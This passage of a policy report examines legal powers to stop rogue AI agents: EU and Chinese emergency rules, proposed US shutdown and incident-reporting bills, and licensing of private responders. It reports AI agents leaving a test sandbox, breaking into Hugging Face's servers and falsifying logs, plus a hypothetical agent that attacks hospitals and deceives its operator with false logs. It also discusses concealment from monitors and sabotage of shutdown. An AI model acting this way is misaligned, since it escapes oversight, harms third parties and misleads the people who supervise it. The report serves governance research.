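| How a dispute can end | Terms that Commerce sets and can revisit | Commitments that the Commission can make binding in a formal decision |
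| Challenge in court | Largely outside the ordinary review of agencies | EU courts |

The exception for urgent cases matters most here, because waiting ten working days could let an agent keep breaking into hospitals. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer's views as soon as possible and promptly review its action. Anthropic had asked for something very similar.

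A recall protects European customers but doesn't stop a model from running elsewhere, because the act regulates models that companies offer on the European market. The Commission might also have struggled to recall the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because that model had never been on sale. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI product within at most 15 working days, but that deadline suits a faulty product better than an AI system that is actively breaking into computers.

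Incident reports may not arrive in time either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Chinese rules with the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. The code lists loss of control as one of its four main risks. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, by which time the attack on Hugging Face was over.

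The Commission had held these powers for only four months by December 2026. In the German wiki case, its known role was to receive OpenAI's incident report. It is unclear how willing it would be to recall a leading American model, since European businesses would lose the service and the US government might well retaliate.

### China's emergency plans

China plans for AI failures as part of its general system for handling disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers authorities should monitor. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country should build early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

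The detailed instructions are in guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what a provider should do before, during and after an incident. The incidents include cyberattacks generated by AI and tampering with a model. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor inputs and outputs automatically and in real time. The guidelines are not binding, and they are aimed at companies that offer generative AI to the public, so an agent that escapes during a developer's own test could fall outside them.

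Chinese authorities have binding powers behind this guidance. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. If a provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. American officials have no clearly equivalent power in peacetime.

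Fewer legal obstacles would save time once officials had decided to act, but would not help them notice a rogue agent or find the machines it runs on. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped because most of its rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security. Chinese developers have also published the weights of many of their best models. Beijing can tell a company to stop serving such a model, but copies that people have already downloaded would keep working, including the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

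## What would the proposed shutdown laws change?

The AI Kill Switch Act would explicitly authorize the US government to order a company to shut down an AI system, and would require the largest companies to be able to comply. But the bill may exempt agents that escape from a test, probably does not cover jailbreaks, and does not apply to a data centre that merely houses a rogue agent. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers internal testing and lets officials act before any harm occurs, but only against much larger dangers. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December 2026.

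### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack is very unlikely to have shaped the bill's definitions, because the text Lieu published has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

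The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Because the act uses market prices, a developer can't get under the limit by owning cheap chips. But as prices fall, developers could use more computing power before the act applied. If an hour on a leading chip costs $2.50, $100 million buys 40 million hours. At half that price, it buys 80 million.

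The company must also offer the system to outsiders, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. New models would have trouble meeting this revenue test. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, a developer that replaces its models every few months might never meet the test for its newest and most capable one. Officials would probably treat successive models as one technology, and the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions by rule within 90 days. Congress could avoid the problem by counting all of a developer's AI revenue.

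### The ability to stop

The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write rules requiring companies to be able to stop running the model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers would also have to be able to throttle their systems. But the bill only directs the department to consider requiring throttling, along with other milder measures. One of these is moving a service to an earlier version of the model, which could keep a hospital's scheduling agent working while the current version was off.

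OpenAI's ten-day shutdown in July suggests that companies could struggle to meet such a requirement. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents and kept 1,213 of them. He found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of those. Where someone could have stopped an agent but did not, what was missing was usually technical. For informational and economic harms, it was more often legal authority. Incident collections favour events that attracted attention, so the percentages are rough, but they support a requirement aimed at agents.

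People don't always use a shutdown switch when they have one. Perez describes a man who got trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. OpenAI's responders likewise could have ended the ExploitGym run on June 27 but chose not to. The bill would still leave that choice to the company until the government ordered it to act.

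### Four kinds of incident

The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
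- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission. Only one of the four kinds of loss of control requires damage, so officials could act against an agent that had falsified its logs but not yet hurt anybody. They could not act on a forecast that a new model would misbehave.

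The wording on concealment is so broad that it would seem to cover a coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitoring tool. Officials would then have to choose a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This requirement is the main protection against an excessive order.

### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance, with an inspection if necessary. Keeping the weights lets investigators rerun the model to find out what went wrong, and stops the company from destroying evidence, but it also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where someone could steal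 it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not pause the order. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when service may resume. This is a common omission. Perez reviewed 40 laws and other AI governance instruments in five jurisdictions and found seven with binding requirements about stopping, none of which fully explained when a system could restart. Only the company could appeal. Customers would be entitled to notice but, like No-IP's customers, would have no way to challenge the order under the bill.

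A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaching its emergency provisions. Even the larger fine might not deter a company with a very successful product, since a model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be considerably riskier to defy.

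### How the act would apply to three cases

For the Hugging Face attack, much would depend on whether an attack that starts in a test and spreads beyond it still counts as testing. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

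The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment. Agents running commands on another company's servers had clearly left that environment, so the exclusion might have ended when they escaped. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Since red-teaming already covers tests in a controlled environment, "other" testing could include tests in an uncontrolled one. OpenAI's lawyers could have reasonably argued that the whole run was exempt. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove that argument.

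OpenAI would presumably qualify as a covered company because of its commercial models, but it is unclear whether the act would also apply to its unreleased prototypes.

An order would have come late in any case, because OpenAI began stopping the agents the day before anyone traced the attack to them. The inspection might have been more useful, since OpenAI's staff reported the shutdown complete several days too early.

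The act probably would not have authorised an order against Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards, but the model was doing what they asked, and they were probably conducting structured testing. An official could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but under that reading almost every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

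The act also would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls instead. If officials had followed the act's procedure, Anthropic could have petitioned by Sunday evening and would have had an answer by the following Friday, June 19. Commerce lifted its controls 11 days later.

In the Brown University example, a mid-sized firm's agent breaks into hospitals and feeds the firm false logs. The act covers this incident, but the firm doesn't earn $500 million from the model, so the department couldn't give it an order. The department could give an order to the developer, but the developer has no control over the firm's copy. The data centre's owner doesn't operate the model, so the act wouldn't apply to it either. A large cloud company that sells access to models on its own machines might count as an operator, which would narrow this gap somewhat.

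Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer, which would deal with this case more directly. CISA might also be able to require developers to keep a working remote switch in every copy they license. That would help with the Brown firm, unless its agent disabled the switch, but it would not help with downloadable models.

### Who has to tell the government?

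Officials can order a shutdown only if they hear about the danger. But in July 2026, OpenAI arguably had no duty under US incident-reporting laws to tell them about the Hugging Face attack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena examined laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The records that agents falsified strengthen the case for deception but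 don't show whether the risk of catastrophe had grown.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover such events much more clearly. Developers of the riskiest models would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of learning that a model had tried to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to a system. The department would have to set a shorter deadline for imminent or continuing dangers. The bill would also cover near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious.

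It excludes behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, but only if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly in deployment. The exclusion probably would not have applied to the July attack, because OpenAI did not design its test to make agents leave the sandbox.

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, called for much faster notice of incidents. He modelled his scheme on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it was safe. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and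 the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

Under Ortega's scheme, staff would not have to argue about whether they had "lost control". If the developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, any agent that did so would trigger a report. But Ortega designed the scheme for publicly deployed systems, so it would have to be extended to internal ones to cover a case like ExploitGym.

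The deadlines make a large difference when applied to the July attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13.

| Proposal | Deadline | Report due if the June 27 alert counted | Report due if only the July 20 discovery counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega, extended to internal systems | 24 hours | June 28 | July 21 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | June 30 | July 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | July 4 | July 27 |
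| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | July 12 | August 4 |

The dates in the third column are optimistic, because staff who thought the run could continue might also have thought it did not need reporting. Even the seven-day report would have arrived on a Saturday and public holiday. Still, a government office could have had a week to ask questions before the first secrets leaked. The Kill Switch Act's report would have been due while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

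Very short reporting deadlines can distract people trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report later. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

Moran's bill is meant to make companies more candid by limiting how the government can use their reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and agencies could not use the information to regulate or punish that developer. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger, so they should still be able to order a shutdown. A regulator that wanted to fine the developer for causing the incident would have to find its own evidence.

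### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new bill, notes that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of those three is "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

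The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also contains its own emergency power, which differs from the Kill Switch Act's in several ways.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage |
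| Internal use of a model | Unclear | Included |
| Who must obey | The covered company | The developer, its affiliates, and anyone with notice who acts in concert with them |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days provisionally, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

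The FRONTIER Act fits the Fable dispute best. Under it, Commerce could have issued a provisional order the same evening if it explained in writing why the danger left no time for a warning. The order would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could then have demanded a hearing. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) emphasises that the Secretary would have to justify the order at such a hearing.

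This would address several of Anthropic's complaints about the June order, but not the lack of a judge. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. Fable was back within 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end before a court could hear most challenges to it.

The bill covers internal use, so it would apply to OpenAI's internal test. But to order a shutdown, officials would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been difficult on June 27. The report seems more likely to have helped than the shutdown order.

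The Brown firm is a closer case. An order could apply to fine-tuned versions of a model, and the firm and its data centre might count as acting in concert with the developer once they had notice of the order. They could reply that the order restricts the developer's conduct, while the firm is running its own copy for its own purposes. A clause naming hosts would be safer than relying on a judge to extend concerted action to cover them.

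The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. Federal officials could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act, unless another law expressly referred to that act's emergency section, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't do. If the bills are read literally, Homeland Security could therefore stop a model over a modest incident but would have to leave a potential catastrophe to Commerce.

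### State laws and SB 1047

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" makes the effect on existing state laws uncertain. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. General consumer laws would still apply.

Much of the criticism dates from the earlier draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. A uniform rule would be simpler for companies, and states have less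 access to intelligence about national security threats. But a state can amend a weak law without waiting for Congress. On November 19, Trahan's office published an outline that would keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by the end of the month.

A state might still be able to require an off switch, because shutdown is not among the three subjects closed to the states. California tried to require one in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have a way of carrying out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's machines. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the machines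 used by customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. The Kill Switch Act places no equivalent duty on hosts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to both federal bills, whose coverage also depends on cost or computing power. California's next major AI safety law, passed in 2025, required disclosure and incident reports but dropped the shutdown clause.

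### Supporters, critics and prospects

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act mostly argue that the ability to stop a powerful system is a minimum requirement. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Lieu argues that AI systems now act in the world as well as answer questions, and that the government needs a clear process for stopping them. The improvised order against Fable supports his argument for a clear process.

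Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would prefer mandatory monitoring. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that the debate shows "how nontechnical various people are". The July incident supports only half of his claim about AI systems, because OpenAI's agents did take over other people's machines, but OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. Better monitoring might have prompted that decision weeks earlier, but the slow shutdown afterwards suggests that companies need both monitoring and a fast way to shut systems down.

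Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill. The New York Sun described him as ambivalent about giving federal officials too much authority over AI companies. His company also distributes downloadable models, which could make a shutdown duty awkward for it. All three bills would keep incident reports largely confidential, so none would provide the public reporting he wants. The FRONTIER Act would publish only anonymised totals once a year. A company might never learn that its stolen passwords appeared in somebody else's report unless officials chose to warn it.

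Other proposals have made little progress. In September, the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying agents and their operators, which could help someone like the German wiki's moderator find out whom to contact.

At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before that Congress ended. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action on Moran's bill since its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June. Any of these bills not enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump promised before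 the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. They will need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

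## Could private responders be licensed?

Private responders could probably be licensed to take brief, reversible steps that an official approves beforehand and an independent body reviews afterwards. No existing scheme works quite like this. Most security licences restrict who may do work that is already lawful, but a responder would need permission to do something that is usually a crime, such as stopping an AI agent on a stranger's server.

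A contract can't give a private responder permission to act on other people's machines, because clients can only pass on rights they already have. A licence can, if the legislature allows it. The licence would define what the holder may do and on what conditions. A host that gets an urgent call could check the caller's identity against a public register. The licensing body could also investigate complaints, impose penalties and revoke licences. These powers matter to bystanders because, unlike clients, they often can't sue or hire a different contractor.

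### Letters of marque

For several centuries, governments licensed private shipowners to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. The licence, called a letter of marque, distinguished a privateer from a pirate. The owners paid for the ship and crew and made their money by selling what they captured.

The United States relied heavily on privateers in the War of 1812, when its navy was small. It licensed about 500 ships, which took more than 1,000 British vessels. An act of June 1812 required the owners to give their names, describe the ship and its crew, and post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150. At least two people with no stake in the ship had to back the bond, which covered damage the privateer did in breach of the law or its instructions. The captain had to keep a journal and hand it to customs officials, and the president could revoke the licence at any time.

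A privateer did not own a captured ship until a prize court had ruled on it. The privateer's captain put some of his crew aboard, sent the ship to a friendly port and gave its papers to the court. Anyone who claimed the ship or cargo could contest the capture. If the judge found the capture lawful, the court sold the ship and the privateer received the proceeds, less costs. If not, the owner got the ship back, and could also win damages if the captain had lacked a good reason to suspect the ship.

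The system worked largely because privateers needed the judgment. Few merchants would pay full price for a ship that its former owner might reclaim, so a privateer had to submit to review to profit. Bystanders could also sue. In *The Amiable Nancy* (1818), the US Supreme Court held the owners of an American privateer liable for losses after its crew robbed a neutral Haitian ship. The Court refused to add punitive damages because the owners had not ordered the robbery.

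These checks were much less effective when a crew robbed a ship at sea and never brought it into port. Britain required bonds too, but so many small privateers robbed neutral ships during the Seven Years' War that Parliament restricted licences for small vessels in 1759. The courts also tended to favour the privateer, because they belonged to his own country, claimants usually had to prove that their property was neutral, and some colonial judges earned fees from the cases before them.

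Britain, France and several other powers abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris in 1856. Their navies no longer needed privateers, which competed with them for sailors and drew governments into disputes with neutral countries. Britain, which had the most merchant ships to lose, also had good reason to deny weaker naval powers a cheap weapon. The United States didn't sign, but it has issued no letters of marque since the War of 1812.

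### The Scam Farms bill

The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, proposed in August 2025 to use them against online criminals. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025) describes the holders as "licensed cyber operators".

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025) would let the president license private people and companies to seize suspected cybercriminals and their property outside the United States, using "all means reasonably necessary". The president would decide who belonged to a criminal enterprise, a term that includes foreign governments.

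The bill keeps the bond, with the president choosing the amount, but leaves out the prize court. It doesn't require the holder to keep a journal, provide for review of seizures or settle who keeps the seized property. The holder might therefore have a privateer's profit motive without needing a court's approval to collect. The bill also applies only abroad, so it would not have helped anyone stop the agents running on OpenAI's machines. Like the AI shutdown bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

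### The August 2026 memorandum

President Trump chose a more cautious model on August 12, 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set up a programme in which vetted American companies spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their systems.

A company must get written approval for a proposed operation from a programme director, who first has to consult a counterpart in the other department. The directors can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit an American or a computer in the United States by mistake must stop and report this immediately. The government reviews each company at least once a year. It may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company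 forfeits if it breaks its contract.

Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the arrangement resembles defence contracting more than privateering. The company acts for the government and has no independent power. Its work may therefore fall within the US hacking law's exemption for law enforcement, but no court has decided whether the exemption covers contractors. Cooper and Chertoff add that the memorandum doesn't address state or foreign hacking laws, third-party lawsuits or insurance.

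The memorandum is also weak on conflicts of interest. Companies may sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about attacks, but must disclose these agreements. However, the memorandum does not clearly forbid a company from proposing an operation that would benefit one of those businesses.

Two months later, on October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and legal protection for the companies in the programme were still unresolved.

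It would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because it targets foreign criminal groups and the agents came from an American company's test. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, still derives a rule for AI agents from it in an article for CEPA, a think tank. Governments would set in advance the thresholds at which hosts could take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking an agent's access or suspending it. Hosts would need public authority to go beyond those limits or enter anyone else's infrastructure.

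Hosts' contracts already let them suspend customers, so they can do much of what the first part of Baldoni's rule would allow. A licence would matter more for the second part, where a responder has to deal with somebody else's machine.

### Licences for guards and cybersecurity firms

In Britain, it is a crime to work as a bouncer or contract security guard without a licence from the Security Industry Authority. The authority checks criminal records, requires training and publishes a register. It can suspend or revoke a licence, and the guard can appeal to a court. A licensed guard has essentially the same legal powers as any other citizen.

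Since 2022, Singapore has required licences for providers of two kinds of cybersecurity service: penetration testing, in which a firm tries to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses, and monitoring a client's systems for attacks. Providers must show that the people in charge are fit for the work and must keep records of each job for at least three years. Working without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison or both. The scheme doesn't cover incident response or let a tester enter a system without its owner's consent.

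The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a lighter approach with its list of assured incident-response firms. It assesses firms at two levels, and the higher level covers attacks on nationally important networks. Joining is voluntary, so a firm that loses its place can keep working, though some clients may avoid it.

There is little evidence that schemes like these improve conduct, and a close parallel, the licensing of wheel clampers in England and Wales, is discouraging. From 2005, people who clamped cars on private land needed a licence. They disabled other people's property, as responders would, and made their money from the fees drivers paid for release. Licensing screened out some criminals, but it did not cap the fees or give drivers an independent appeal. Complaints about extortionate charges continued, and Parliament banned most clamping on private land in 2012.

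Broader research on licensing is not much more encouraging. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that stricter rules usually raised prices but improved quality in only two of 12 studies. But those studies mostly compared stricter and looser rules in ordinary trades, so they provide little evidence about a field in which unlicensed people may not act at all.

The firm would need a licence as well as the person on duty, because an AI responder's mistakes could come from understaffing or a badly tested tool. Britain's scheme for security guards originally licensed individual guards but not the companies that employed them. The public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found failings in how companies had organised security at the venue, and recommended licensing the companies too.

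### Licensed auditors for AI developers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives that also provides for emergency orders, contains the most detailed proposal for licensing a private check on AI developers. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The auditor would assess how well the developer controlled catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models.

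The auditor would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad report. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence from the industry. An auditor would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give auditors a strong reason to document the problems they find.

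But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, as polluting factories did in Gujarat. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to reward good auditors, since no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive one, but developers might also avoid strict auditors.

The bill also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes they fail to prevent. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. An auditor that only writes reports may need this protection to get insurance. The same protection would be far too generous for a responder that switches off other people's systems, when even privateers had to post a bond.

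Regulators may also struggle to tell good auditors from bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Testing responders should be easier, because an examiner can release an agent into a simulated network and see whether the candidate stops it without disrupting the rest of the network.

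An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not shut a system down itself, but would have up to 72 hours to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could order a shutdown.

| Scheme | What the holder may do | Who approves each act | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US letter of marque, 1812 | Capture enemy ships | A prize court, afterwards | Loss of bond, damages |
| Scam Farms bill | Seize cybercriminals and their property abroad | No separate approval | Loss of bond |
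| US memorandum, 2026 | Spy on and disrupt foreign criminals' systems | Officials, beforehand | Loss of contract and any bond |
| British security licence | Work as a guard, with a citizen's ordinary powers | The client | Loss of licence |
| Singapore's cybersecurity licence | Test or monitor a consenting client's systems | The client | Fines, loss of licence |
| FRONTIER Act auditor | Inspect the largest AI developers | No separate approval | Loss of licence |

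### A licence for AI responders

A workable licence could combine approval beforehand, as in the memorandum, with review afterwards, as in the prize court. It would cover only steps aimed at a particular agent, such as cancelling its credentials, cutting its connections or suspending the account or rented machine it runs on. These steps correspond to the second rung and the mildest version of the fourth on Brown University's ladder of responses. The licence would not let a private firm turn off a whole model, data centre or network, because that would affect too many bystanders.

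The responder would first take its evidence to the host, which would have to answer within an hour at any time of day. If the host agreed, it would suspend the agent itself. If it refused or didn't answer, the responder could ask a public official on call for written permission to act. The responder could enter a machine without the host's help only as a last resort, and only if delay was likely to cause serious harm. The permission would name the agent and the machine and expire after 24 hours unless a judge extended it. The legislature would have to exempt these acts from hacking law.

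The responder would also have to save a copy of the agent and its logs, much as a privateer had to bring the captured ship into port. It would have to record its own actions in a log it could not alter. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recommends tamper-proof logs for companies that use AI under the memorandum, and recommends that officials certify each AI system beforehand. Responders will probably use AI agents to pursue rogue ones, so they need the same rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that AI tools could exceed their approved limits and cause a company to forfeit its bond "at machine speed".

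No responder could use these powers for the victim, the deployer, the developer or any other client with a stake in the outcome. A firm hired by the victim could still defend the victim's systems and collect evidence there. A second responder would decide whether to go further, and would come from a rota paid by a common fund like the one proposed earlier for investigators.

Within a week, an independent panel would decide whether the responder had acted properly, after hearing from anyone the shutdown had harmed. The fund would hold back part of the fee until the panel ruled, giving responders the same reason to cooperate that privateers had. The fund would pay the same amount for a sound decision to leave an agent alone.

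The right size for a bond depends on how often the panel would catch abuse. Suppose a dishonest responder could make $50,000 by disabling a competitor's agent. With a $1 million bond and a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the responder would gain. If the chance is only one in 25, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the fraud becomes profitable. Better logs could deter fraud as effectively as a bigger bond by making it easier to catch. The responder would also need insurance for honest mistakes, since wrongly interrupting one hospital could use up the whole $1 million.

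In the earlier example, where a payroll company wrongly accused a hospital's scheduling agent, a responder from the rota would first ask the company whether it had ever given the agent access. If nobody there knew, the responder could ask the host to block only the agent's traffic to the company until somebody found out.

A register might also have helped Hugging Face in July, when commercial AI models blocked many of its requests to analyse the attack. Developers could give people on the register access to models with fewer restrictions, and withdraw it from anyone who lost their licence.

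### Objections to a licence

Written approval takes time, which is a serious problem if an agent can do its damage in minutes. Officials could reduce the delay by approving some steps in advance, as Baldoni suggests. For example, they might let any licensed responder have an agent frozen for an hour while an official reads the evidence. But a lack of permission did not delay the response in July, and a licence would have helped only after somebody had traced the agents.

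Licensing can also shield established firms from competition, because they can more easily afford vetting, bonds and staff on call all night. To limit this, the memorandum requires eligibility rules that admit small specialist companies as well as large ones. An AI licence could go further by exempting ordinary incident response. Any firm could still work on its client's own systems without a licence, and would need one only to act on other people's machines.

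CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits. That support raises a similar suspicion about developers, which the bill mostly addresses by limiting the licensed audits to the largest companies.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, is harder to prevent. The Council on Foreign Relations raises concerns about proposals for an industry-funded AI oversight body modelled on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. A common fund for responders would have the same weakness unless the government collected the money and set the rates. There may also be so few capable responders that the licensing body hesitates to suspend one. It would need staff who could do the work themselves, to judge the responders and to replace one at short notice. Baldoni warns that public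 authority "exists only on paper" without such expertise.

Foreign law is the hardest limit to overcome. Written approval from the US government would not protect a responder from other countries' hacking laws, and the government itself might also be sued. WilmerHale (2026) cites *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi*, in which the UK Supreme Court held that foreign states have no immunity from damages claims for hacking people in Britain.

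Letters of marque were valid abroad because other seafaring countries recognised them and followed broadly similar prize law. No similar arrangement exists for AI responders. Governments could agree to recognise one another's licences, or a responder could pass its evidence to a licensed counterpart abroad, who would ask a local official for permission to act. Without either arrangement, a responder who traces an agent to a foreign server can do little more than ask the host to stop it.

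## When should the power to shut down sit with a public body?

A public body should be able to order a shutdown when the system's owner refuses to act, can't be reached or has lost control. It should also have the final say over steps that would cut off many bystanders. Otherwise the owner should act first, because it usually knows the system better and can stop it sooner. But owners bear only part of the harm their systems do to others, so a public body needs enough information to tell when an owner is waiting too long.

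### Six criteria

Ownership and consent matter most. Shutting down a system without the owner's consent overrides the owner's rights, and a private firm with a paying client has too much at stake to make that decision alone.

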